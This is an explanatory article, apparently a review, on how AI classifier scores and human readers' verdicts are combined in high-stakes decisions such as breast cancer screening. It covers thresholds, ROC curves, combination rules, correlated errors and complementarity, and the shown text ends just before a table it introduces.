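# Combining AI and human judgements in high-stakes decisions: thresholds, disagreements and late outcomes

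## How two readers make one decision, and how the result is measured

Some institutions have two readers judge every case separately, then use a rule to turn the two verdicts into one action. Traditionally both readers are trained people, but one can now be a classifier, a program that gives each case (such as an X-ray, a case file or an exam essay) a score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a positive verdict. An institution that pairs a person with a classifier has to decide where to set the threshold, what to do when the two disagree, and how to tell whether the pair does better than either would alone.

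Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence, partly because most European programmes already had two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) before AI arrived, and partly because of its size. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. Tuberculosis screening, bail, child protection and exam scoring pose the same problem in other conditions. These decisions are high-stakes because their errors cause severe but unequal harm. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm causes anxiety and sometimes a needless biopsy. Feedback on whether the decisions were right also comes years late or never.

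### One mammogram through a double-reading programme

England invites women between 50 and 70 for breast screening every three years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how each case is decided. Two readers, who may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. (In machine-learning papers, "recall" means the share of true cases found, which medicine calls sensitivity.) If neither reader recalls her, she gets a normal result and waits for her next invitation. If both do, she usually goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. If they disagree, a tie-break rule applies and the case goes to arbitration, where a further reader or a panel reviews it and decides.

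*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 1,119,191 women screened in England between 2012 and 2014. Of every 1,000 women screened, the two readers disagreed about roughly 34. After arbitration, the programme recalled 41 of every 1,000, and 9 of those recalled had cancer.

Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others send every proposed recall to arbitration. Warren and colleagues compared one centre of each kind. The centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of its cases to arbitration, and the one that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 11.3%. Readers at the second centre proposed more recalls, but the difference disappeared after arbitration, so a reader's verdict seems to depend partly on who will check it. Norway also reviews cases that both readers score as positive. Each reader scores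 each breast from 1 to 5, and a 2 from either reader is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting and 3.2% ended in recall.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 Dutch screens. The first readers' verdicts led to 2,928 recalls, which found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. These extra recalls were less likely to find cancer, but without them the 82 cancers would have gone unnoticed for a time.

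Interval cancers are those found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The English government's guidance, *Breast screening*, puts the rate at about 3 per 1,000 women screened. Most are not reading errors. When the earlier mammograms are reviewed, about 80% show no sign of cancer, 13% show changes too subtle for most readers to detect, and 7% show something most readers would have caught. That last group amounts to about one in every 5,000 women screened.

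### Where the classifier goes

In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI system, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, on the first mammograms of 89,855 Korean women. The system gives every pixel an abnormality score. Each view's score is its highest pixel score, and each breast's score is the higher of its two view scores. The researchers counted a woman as positive if either breast scored 10% or more. This cut-off is called the threshold, or operating point. Moving it to 5% or 20% would change which women count as positive, but not their scores.

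It is tempting to read a score of 10% as a one-in-ten chance of cancer. In this group, only 1.5% of the women at or above the threshold had cancer. The score puts cases in order of suspicion, and somebody still has to decide where to cut. (The Norwegian readers' 1-to-5 scale works the same way, with the cut at 2.)

A screening service can use such a score in three ways. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found all three among 13 studies.

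- In parallel reading, the classifier takes the place of one of the two human readers. Person and classifier each produce a verdict on every case, and a rule combines them.
- In the advisory arrangement, the person looks at the AI's marks or score before deciding. Only the person's verdict counts, and it may already contain the AI's.
- In sorting, or triage, the score determines who reads the case. Low-scoring mammograms may get one human reader in place of two, or none at all.

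Actual programmes mix these arrangements. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, which is sorting. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, which is advice. A good result from such a design is evidence for the programme as a whole, but it cannot show how well two separate verdicts combine.

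Parallel reading does not imply a particular rule for combining the two readings, although "parallel" often does in the literature on diagnostic tests. In the National Academies' *Combining Information Sources in Medical Diagnosis and Security Screening*, for example, a parallel test is positive if any component is. The choice of rule changes the pair's errors a good deal.

Ordinary double reading is not always parallel either. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report that second readers could see the first reader's decision at four of five UK services. Of the 43 English centres that Cooper and colleagues analysed, 23 showed the second reader that decision, 14 hid it, and 6 did some of each. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screen, the second reader's chance of also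 recalling her was 74.7% if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, seeing the decision made no difference. Centres chose their own practice, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but second readers seem to be deferring to the first reader's decisions to recall. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, recalls agreed through deference do not go to arbitration.

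A classifier's result will often be ready before the first human reading. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at two London services, the AI result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human read came two days later. The software therefore has to hide the AI's result until the human has decided if the two judgements are to be independent. In the Aberdeen study by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, readers got the AI's output only after routine double reading had finished, and only for women whom the AI had flagged and the humans had not recalled.

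### Counting errors when the condition is rare

Suppose 10,000 women attend and 1% of them have cancer. That 1% is the prevalence. A reader, human or AI, produces these invented but realistic counts:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict | 75 | 396 | 471 |
| Negative verdict | 25 | 9,504 | 9,529 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader calls positive (75 of 100, or 75%). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader calls negative (9,504 of 9,900, or 96%). Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer (75 of 471, or 16%). Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a reader who never recalled anybody would be right 99% of the time.

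Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the reader:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If specificity falls from 96% to 94%, false alarms rise by half, from 396 to 594, and the predictive value falls to 11%. A two-point fall in sensitivity would mean only two more missed cancers. The effects differ because specificity applies to the 9,900 women without cancer and sensitivity to the 100 with it. If 30% of the women had cancer, the same fall in specificity would add 140 false alarms to a group with 2,250 correctly flagged cancers, and the predictive value would fall only from 89% to 84%. In Kwon and colleagues' young Korean group, where prevalence was 0.16%, a specificity of 93.0% still left about 65 false alarms for every cancer the AI flagged.

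This affects how to read claims that an AI is "non-inferior" to a radiologist, meaning not worse by more than a margin agreed in advance. Kelly and colleagues set that margin at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the example above, a five-point drop in specificity would mean 495 more false alarms. They found a much smaller difference, with specificity of 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first human reader. Among some 114,000 women without cancer, that is still roughly 1,000 more false alarms, but the AI also picked out about 200 more cancers.

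All these measures need a ground truth, and its definition changes the results more than most differences between readers do. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI's sensitivity was 54% when they counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screen, and 91% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found. Kwon and colleagues used a 12-month follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts interval cancers in MASAI for up to two years after the last scheduled screen. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up are not comparable.

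### The ROC curve

A classifier's sensitivity depends on the threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tests four thresholds on about a million Norwegian examinations, which included 7,789 screen-detected and interval cancers. The cancer counts below come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from the totals.

| Share of examinations called positive | Cancers caught | Sensitivity | False alarms (approx.) | Specificity | PPV |
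|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3,942 | 50.6% | 6,200 | 99.4% | 39% |
| Top 2% | 4,813 | 61.8% | 15,500 | 98.5% | 24% |
| Top 3% | 5,215 | 67.0% | 25,300 | 97.5% | 17% |
| Top 10% | 6,238 | 80.1% | 95,500 | 90.5% | 6% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. It climbs steeply and then flattens. Flagging the top 2% of cases instead of the top 1% adds about 11 false alarms for each additional cancer found, while going from 3% to 10% adds about 69. The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the curve does not show.

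The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1; the Norwegian figure was 0.922. The AUC is a convenient summary but slightly misleading, because it averages over thresholds that no programme could use in practice.

A human reader who only says "recall" or "don't recall" appears on this plot as a single point, which makes comparison with the AI difficult. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the AI had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the first reader. This could mean that the AI separates cancers from normal tissue better, or only that its threshold was looser. One can distinguish these explanations by moving the AI along its curve until its specificity equals the human's, then comparing sensitivities. A later analysis of this kind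 suggested that the AI would have remained competitive in the number of cancers it found.

### The four-cell table

Sensitivity and specificity describe one reader at a time. A pair's performance also depends on whether the two readers make errors on the same cases. A four-cell table shows this by counting the cases where both readers are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, and both are wrong. Cases with the condition and cases without it need separate tables.

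*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives such counts for 401,682 English women whose two human readers worked blind to each other. The first two columns below combine their first and subsequent screens. One cell printed in the paper contradicts its row and column totals, so the sum here uses the totals. The last column shows the human and AI pair from Kwon and colleagues, with the radiologist as first reader.

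| | Two humans, cancer | Two humans, no cancer | Radiologist and AI, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 3,251 | 371,828 | 79 |
| Only first reader right | 262 | 5,948 | 21 |
| Only second reader right | 418 | 7,634 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 2,925 | 9,416 | 26 |
| Total | 6,856 | 394,826 | 143 |

The Korean radiologists caught 100 of the 143 cancers and the AI caught 96. From those totals alone, the number caught by both could be anywhere from 53 to 96, and the number missed by both anywhere from 0 to 43. Only the full table shows that both missed the same 26. These counts also depend on the patients and on how thoroughly researchers look for missed cancers. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, where ultrasound and other tests found many cancers that the mammogram reading had missed, the radiologists and the AI missed the same 145 of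 454 cancers.

The figures in the English columns are also uncertain. The 2,925 cancers that neither reader recalled were found later, up to the next screen, and many may not have been visible at the time. The "no cancer" column includes 38,981 women with no data from the next screening round.

In the middle rows, the two readers disagreed about 14,262 women, of whom 680, about one in 21, had cancer. An arbiter therefore spends most of the time dismissing false alarms, and has to do so without dismissing the few cancers among them. Under a pure tie-break rule, the arbiter can't correct the mistakes in the bottom row, because both readers made them and so agreed.

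## Rules for combining two verdicts, and the effect of shared errors

Every sensible rule follows two readers when they agree, so sensible rules differ only over the middle rows of the four-cell table, where one reader is right and the other is wrong. The either-positive rule recalls all of these cases, the both-positive rule recalls none, and the tie-break rule sends them to a third reader. Two yes-or-no verdicts can be combined into one in sixteen ways. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, note that if both readers do better than chance, the only options worth considering are either-positive, both-positive, or following one reader. Any other useful rule needs more information, either from a third reader or from the score behind the classifier's verdict.

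### When errors are independent

Two new readers assess the same 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The human reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. If their errors are independent given the truth, the AI misses 15% of the cancers the human caught and 15% of those the human missed. Among women without cancer, it falsely flags 8% of those the human cleared and 8% of those the human flagged. The chance that a woman receives any given pair of verdicts, given whether she has cancer, is then the product of the two readers' separate probabilities.

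Write Seₕ and Spₕ for the human's sensitivity and specificity, and Seₐ and Spₐ for the AI's. The either-positive rule misses a cancer only if both readers miss it, and clears a healthy woman only if both clear her:

Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ) = 1 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 97%

Specificity = Spₕ × Spₐ = 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%

The both-positive rule swaps the two formulas. It finds a cancer only if both readers find it, and raises a false alarm only if both do:

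Sensitivity = Seₕ × Seₐ = 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

Specificity = 1 − (1 − Spₕ)(1 − Spₐ) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.08 = 99.6%

Under the tie-break rule, the pair gets a case right if both readers are right, or if they disagree and the third reader is right. If the third reader is a second human as good as the first, with sensitivity Seₜ and specificity Spₜ:

Sensitivity = SeₕSeₐ + [Seₕ(1 − Seₐ) + (1 − Seₕ)Seₐ] × Seₜ = 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 91.2%

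Specificity = SpₕSpₐ + [Spₕ(1 − Spₐ) + (1 − Spₕ)Spₐ] × Spₜ = 0.874 + 0.122 × 0.95 = 99.0%

The four cells behind these figures are:

| | 100 women with cancer | 9,900 women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 8,653 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 752 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 455 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 40 |

The readers disagree about roughly 1,237 women, 29 of whom have cancer. A programme that switched from the both-positive rule to the either-positive rule would recall all of these women. It would find 29 more cancers but also produce about 1,208 more false alarms, or 42 for each additional cancer found.

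The tie-break looks much better than either. It finds 91 cancers with 100 false alarms, while the human alone finds 80 with 495. But this depends on the third reader being as good on disputed cases as on ordinary ones, and disputed cases are presumably harder. If the third reader did no better than a coin toss, the tie-break would only produce the average of the two original readers, 82.5% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity. (Some statisticians have actually proposed settling a share of disagreements at random. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that two people with identical results could then get different diagnoses.)

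The order of reading doesn't affect these formulas, but it does affect the workload. If the AI goes first under the both-positive rule, the human needs to read only the 877 cases it flagged, because the combined verdict on the others is already negative. Under the either-positive rule, the human needs to read only the other 9,123. Böttcher and colleagues show that reading in sequence gives the same sensitivity and specificity as having both readers judge everything. This holds for a human reader only if they judge the remaining cases the same way they would when reading all of them.

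### When the readers share errors

Independence would require every cancer to be equally hard to find, but some are harder than others. Suppose 8 of the 100 cancers are invisible on a mammogram, so both readers miss them. Even if their readings of the other 92 are completely independent, the human's 80 detections and the AI's 85 will have about 74 cancers in common (80 × 85 / 92), where the independence formula gives 68. The overlap is larger because both readers face the same difficult cases, even though neither has influenced the other or learned the same habits.

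The excess is the covariance for positive cases, c₊. It equals the share of cancers that both readers catch minus the share they would both catch if independent, here 0.74 − 0.68 = 0.06. A separate covariance, c₋, does the same job for healthy women whom both readers clear. Each covariance adds to the "both right" and "both wrong" cells and subtracts the same amount from each of the two middle cells. The combination formulas then become, as in a veterinary paper on sheep tests, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*:

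Either-positive sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Seₕ)(1 − Seₐ) − c₊

Either-positive specificity = SpₕSpₐ + c₋

Both-positive sensitivity = SeₕSeₐ + c₊

Both-positive specificity = 1 − (1 − Spₕ)(1 − Spₐ) − c₋

The readers' error rates limit how large the covariances can be. The share of cancers that both readers catch can't exceed the lower of their two sensitivities, so c₊ can't exceed that lower sensitivity minus the product of the two. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this limit, and the matching limit for specificity, to bound its estimates. In the example, the limits are 0.12 for c₊ and 0.046 for c₋.

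The table below repeats the example with c₊ = 0.06 and c₋ = 0.01. These values correspond to correlations between the two verdicts of 0.42 among women with cancer and 0.17 among women without. The tie-break row still assumes that the third reader is as good on disputed cases as on any others.

| | Cancers found, independent | False alarms, independent | Cancers found, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
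|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80 | 495 | 80 | 495 |
| AI alone | 85 | 792 | 85 | 792 |
| Either-positive | 97 | 1,247 | 91 | 1,148 |
| Both-positive | 68 | 40 | 74 | 139 |
| Tie-break | 91 | 100 | 88 | 189 |

When both readers tend to miss the same cancers, the either-positive rule detects six fewer cancers, because the second reader catches fewer of the first reader's misses. The both-positive rule detects six more, because the two readers detect the same cancer more often. When both readers tend to flag the same healthy women, the either-positive rule recalls fewer women in total, but false alarms under the both-positive rule more than triple, because the second reader rules out fewer of the first reader's false alarms.

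Shared errors lower both the sensitivity and the specificity of the tie-break rule if the third reader is right in more than half of disputed cases. Covariance changes sensitivity by c₊ × (1 − 2Seₜ), where Seₜ is the third reader's sensitivity on disputed cancers, and specificity follows the same pattern. When the first two readers make the same error, the case is not disputed, so it never reaches the third reader, who could have corrected it.

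Fanshawe and colleagues show how wrong it can be to assume that errors are independent, using records of 1,309 patients in Oxford who had each taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers, with a specificity of 90.1%. If errors were independent, calling a patient positive when either test was positive should have given 99.0% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity. In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, while specificity was 86.4%. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but the 1,299 patients without cancer are enough to show that the false alarms overlapped.

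Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, but the breast screening counts above show the same effect. In Kwon and colleagues' Korean data, the radiologist and the AI both missed 26 of the 143 cancers, compared with about 14 expected if their errors were independent. That is a covariance of 0.08, or a correlation of 0.39. For Quinn and colleagues' pairs of English human readers, the correlation on cancers works out at 0.80. An AI may be a much more independent second reader than another person, but these two correlations are not enough to establish that. Many of the cancers that both English readers missed were probably invisible at the time, and invisible cancers raise the correlation between any two readers.

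### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies the tie-break rule as a replacement for a vote among three people. A person and an AI each judge the case first, and a second person decides when they disagree. At least one person therefore approves every final decision, which matters where law or public trust requires a human to be responsible.

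Let pₕ be the chance that a person is right and pₐ the chance that the AI is. If errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)pₕ + (1 − pₕ)pₐpₕ

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the AI. Some rearranging gives:

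pₕ² + 2pₕ(1 − pₕ)pₐ

This version makes it easier to see what the AI contributes. If both people would judge the case correctly, the outcome is correct whatever the AI does, because either the AI agrees with the first person or the second person outvotes it. If both people would be wrong, the outcome is wrong. The AI matters only when the two people would split, which happens with probability 2pₕ(1 − pₕ), and then the outcome follows the AI. In a three-person majority vote, the third person has exactly this casting vote. So the accuracy of the tree minus that of the vote is:

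2pₕ(1 − pₕ)(pₐ − pₕ)

This is zero when the AI is as accurate as a person. The tree is then a majority vote among two people and the AI.

The tree saves work because the AI provides one of the two judgements that every case needs. Each case takes one human reading, plus a second if the person and the AI disagree. A three-person vote takes two readings, plus a third if the first two people disagree. If the AI and the people are equally accurate, disagreements are equally common under both rules, so the tree saves exactly one human reading per case. When the AI and each person are right 80% of the time, the tree needs 1.32 human readings per case and the vote needs 2.32, a saving of 43%. On six real datasets, Berger and colleagues found savings of 28% to 44%.

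A single accuracy figure hides so much in screening that the formula has to be applied separately to women with and without cancer. In the running example, three human readers like the first would reach 89.6% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity. Replacing one of them with the AI changes these to 91.2% and 99.0%, because the AI has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than a human. The programme would find 1.6 more cancers and raise 28 more false alarms, while human readings would fall from about 21,000 to about 11,200.

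These calculations still assume that the verdicts are independent. To relax this assumption, Berger and colleagues treat the first reader as a leader. Each other reader copies the leader's verdict with some fixed probability, and otherwise judges independently. The copying is only a mathematical way to produce correlated verdicts, and the readers don't need to see each other's answers.

In the running example, the tie-break does much worse than under full independence if the second human copies the first human's verdict half the time and the covariances between the first human and the AI stay at 0.06 and 0.01. The second human now catches 90% of the cancers the first human caught, but only 40% of those the first human missed. The first human and the AI disagree on 17 cancers, and the AI is right about 11 of them, so the second human often sides with the wrong reader. The tie-break catches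 84 cancers and raises 342 false alarms, compared with 91 and 100 under full independence. It still beats a single human on both counts, but it catches one cancer fewer than the AI would alone.

The same kind of correlation also weakens the three-person vote. If people share more errors with each other than with the AI, a third person adds little new information, and Berger and colleagues show that the tree can then beat the vote even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than a person. If everyone's errors are highly correlated, no combination of accuracies lets the tree beat both the vote and the AI alone. According to the formula, if errors are independent and people are right 80% of the time, the tree beats the AI until the AI reaches 94% accuracy. However, the tree did not beat the AI on any of the six real datasets.

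A programme can also adjust the tree by changing the AI's threshold, which it can't do with an all-human vote. At a threshold of 0, the AI calls every case positive, so a positive from the first person stands and a negative goes to the second person. The tree then becomes an either-positive rule for two humans. At the other extreme, the AI calls every case negative, and the tree becomes a both-positive rule. Thresholds in between let a programme move gradually between the two rules.

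### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Berger and colleagues call these two extremes polyarchy and hierarchy. The names come from the economists Sah and Stiglitz, whose *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) analyses how organisations choose projects when everybody makes mistakes. In their hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which makes the final choice. In their polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. They compare the hierarchy to electrical relays in series and the polyarchy to relays in parallel.

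If each bureau or firm accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two judges disagree. It is positive for both good and bad projects, so the polyarchy always rejects fewer good projects and accepts more bad ones. Which structure does better depends on how many projects are good, how much a good one earns and how much a bad one loses. In the screening example, it depends on whether detecting 29 cancers justifies 1,208 false alarms.

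Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of n members that accept a project if at least k approve. The chance of acceptance is:

Σ (from j = k to n) of [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Either-positive requires one positive vote out of two (k = 1, n = 2), both-positive requires two out of two (k = 2, n = 2), and the tie-break requires two out of three (k = 2, n = 3). A simple majority has been shown to be the best rule if members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and if accepting a project at random would break even on average. The human reader in the running example misses 20% of cancers but raises false alarms for 5% of healthy women, so the first condition fails. The tie-break is a compromise that is easy to run, but this result gives no reason to think it is the best rule for screening.

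All these formulas keep each judge's error rates fixed while the rule changes. The 1985 paper warns that the structure also affects how individuals judge. This probably happened at the English centre that sent every proposed recall to arbitration.

### Which kind of agreement helps

The results so far hold at one pair of thresholds. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend them to the whole ROC curve in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. They consider two ways of using an AI to shorten a radiologist's worklist. In a rule-out design, the AI dismisses the lowest-scoring cases and the radiologist reads the rest. The programme recalls a woman only if she passes the AI's threshold and the radiologist calls her positive, so this is a both-positive rule. In a rule-in design, the AI sends the highest-scoring women straight to recall and the radiologist reads the rest,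 so this is an either-positive rule.

They fix the AI's threshold and vary the radiologist's, which traces an ROC curve for the pair. Their theorem concerns the area under the part of the curve that the pair can reach. For example, a rule-out pair can never raise more false alarms than the AI lets through. For a rule-out design, the area grows as the AI's and the radiologist's scores become more correlated among women with cancer, and shrinks as they become more correlated among women without. For a rule-in design, both effects reverse. In each case, only the correlation between the scores changes, while each reader's own ROC curve stays the same.

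The proof uses copulas, functions that combine two separate distributions into a joint one, with a setting that controls how strongly the two move together. Raising that setting makes it more likely that both scores are above their thresholds. For the rule-out pair, this improves sensitivity among women with cancer but worsens the false-positive rate among healthy women. For the rule-in pair, the chance that at least one reader is positive equals the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both are positive, so a higher correlation lowers it. Mastrianni and colleagues prove these results for four common families of copula, then for any family in which the dependence rises steadily with the setting.

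A rule-out device should flag the cancers that radiologists flag, but its false alarms should fall on different healthy women. It therefore makes little sense to aim simply for more or less overall agreement with radiologists. An AI trained to imitate radiologists would probably share both their detections and their false alarms, and the theorem does not determine which effect would be larger.

To check their model, Mastrianni and colleagues used three sets of mammograms that already had radiologists' verdicts and AI scores.

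| Dataset | With cancer | Without cancer | Correlation, with cancer | Correlation, without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED, United States | 119 images | 271 images | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| CSAW-CC, Sweden | 873 women | 7,850 women | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Radboud, Netherlands | 75 women | 75 women | 0.45 | 0.29 |

In all three datasets, the radiologist and the AI agreed more about the cancers than about the healthy cases. This pattern favours ruling out and works against ruling in. The correlations are rough, especially for the first two datasets, where the radiologists gave only a coarse category or a yes-or-no answer.

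In the American data, the AI was less accurate than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.79 against their 0.85. The radiologists alone had 76.3% sensitivity and 76.8% specificity. One of the AI thresholds tested would dismiss half of the healthy images and keep 85% of the cancerous ones. If errors were independent, letting the AI rule out images at this threshold would lower sensitivity to 64.9% and raise specificity to 88.4%. The actual figures were 69.7% and 88.2%. Sensitivity was almost five points higher than predicted because the AI and the radiologists tended to detect the same cancers. On healthy images they agreed little more than chance would produce, so specificity was very close to the prediction.

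In the Swedish data, the AI was better and the correlation on cancers was higher. The researchers split the women into four groups by breast density and set the AI to rule out half of the healthy women overall. Sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any group, while specificity rose by four to seven points.

The Dutch data allowed a more detailed check, because 12 radiologists had scored every case from 0 to 100. Mastrianni and colleagues compared predicted and actual curves for a radiologist of about median performance, covering ruling out, ruling in, and doing both at once. The predicted curves fitted well when they used the measured correlations, but not when they assumed independence.

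This is good evidence that anyone forecasting a pair's performance should measure the correlations first, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic. The researchers simulated these designs by taking verdicts that radiologists had already given and overriding them wherever the AI would have decided. A radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the easy negatives may well recall a larger share of the remaining cases, and Mastrianni and colleagues themselves think the threshold is unlikely to stay the same. The theorem's central claim, about what happens when a correlation changes, rests on the proof. The datasets could not test it directly because each has only one correlation for cancers and one for healthy cases.

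### Combining scores instead of verdicts

Every rule so far discards information, because a classifier gives the same verdict on a mammogram that scores just above the threshold as on one that scores at the top of the scale. With only two readers, weighting their votes doesn't help, because the pair will always follow the reader with the greater weight.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, keep the person's answer as a plain label but use the AI's full probability. Their method needs two ingredients. The first is the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true state. For a yes-or-no decision, it contains just the sensitivity, the specificity and the two error rates. The second is a calibrated AI probability, meaning one adjusted so that, of the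 cases given 10%, about 10% really are positive. If the person's answer is i, the combined probability that the truth is j is:

φᵢⱼmⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖmₖ

Here φᵢⱼ is the chance that the person answers i when the truth is j, and mⱼ is the AI's calibrated probability for j. The sum runs over all possible truths.

With two possible truths, this amounts to multiplying odds. In the running example, the human is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely to say "yes" for a woman with cancer as for a woman without, so a "yes" multiplies the AI's odds by 16. A "no" multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If the AI gives a woman a 2% chance of cancer, a human "yes" raises it to 25% and a "no" lowers it to 0.4%. If the AI gives her a 30% chance, a human "no" still leaves it at 8%.

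If the programme recalls everyone whose combined probability is at least 5%, it is in effect using two AI thresholds. A woman the human flagged is recalled if the AI's probability is at least 0.33%, while a woman the human cleared is recalled only if it is at least 20%. The simpler rules are extreme cases of this. Either-positive sets the first threshold to zero, so the human's "yes" is always enough, and both-positive sets the second above 100%, so a woman the human cleared is never recalled.

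Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of everyday images that online workers had labelled. On the first set, the human labels were wrong 4.6% of the time, one of the AI models was wrong 6.1% of the time, and the combination was wrong 2.9% of the time. On the second set, which used deliberately distorted images, the rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. Adding the AI therefore cut the human error rate by about a third, even though the AI was less accurate than the people. A version that used only the AI's labels did much worse, and on the first set it failed to produce a useful combination.

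Calibration affected the combined result even when the AI's own accuracy stayed the same. The researchers took models that gave identical answers and changed only their confidence. If a model was overconfident, its answers outweighed the human's, and the combined error rate approached the model's own. If it was underconfident, the combination just followed the human.

Ten labelled examples were enough to fit the method on pictures of animals and vehicles, but a sample of ten women from a screening programme would usually include no cancers, so it could not be used to estimate the reader's sensitivity. Kerrigan and colleagues also offer a version that learns without the true answers, but it needs more data.

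The formula also assumes that the person and the AI err independently given the truth. The paper reports only weak dependence in its two image sets, but the mammography correlations are larger. With the shared errors assumed earlier (c₊ = 0.06 and c₋ = 0.01), a human "yes" on a woman the AI has already flagged should multiply the odds of cancer by about 5, but the formula would multiply them by 16.

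## When a human and AI pair beats its better member

A pair achieves complementarity if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) write this as L(pair) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is the loss from errors on the same set of cases. Beating only the human is easier, because a pair can do it by copying an AI that is better than the human.

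Complementarity compares a pair only with its better member, so two poor readers can achieve it and still perform poorly together. An average over all cases can also hide a group of people for whom the pair does worse, and the measure doesn't account for the time the pair spends. In screening, there may be no single "better member", because one reader can have higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by measuring overall accuracy, which is less misleading when positive cases are common.

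The usual baseline is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Berger and colleagues summarise it as finding that pairs often did worse than their better member. Ferrario and colleagues cite it as evidence that pairs can beat humans working alone. Together, these findings suggest that the AI often helps the person without the person helping the AI.

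### What has to happen when the two disagree

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a human and AI pair is more accurate than either member alone. Suppose the pair always accepts a verdict its members agree on. Its accuracy can then differ from the AI's only where it sides with the human against the AI. Each of these cases adds a correct answer if the human was right and loses one if the human was wrong. The pair therefore beats the AI only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the human, and beats the human only if the same is true when it sides with the AI. If the AI is the more accurate member, meeting the first condition guarantees the second, so the result depends only on how often people are right when they overrule the AI.

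Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The AI acted as an adviser rather than a parallel reader, but the same arithmetic applies. The last two columns show the number of cases where a clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their original diagnosis.

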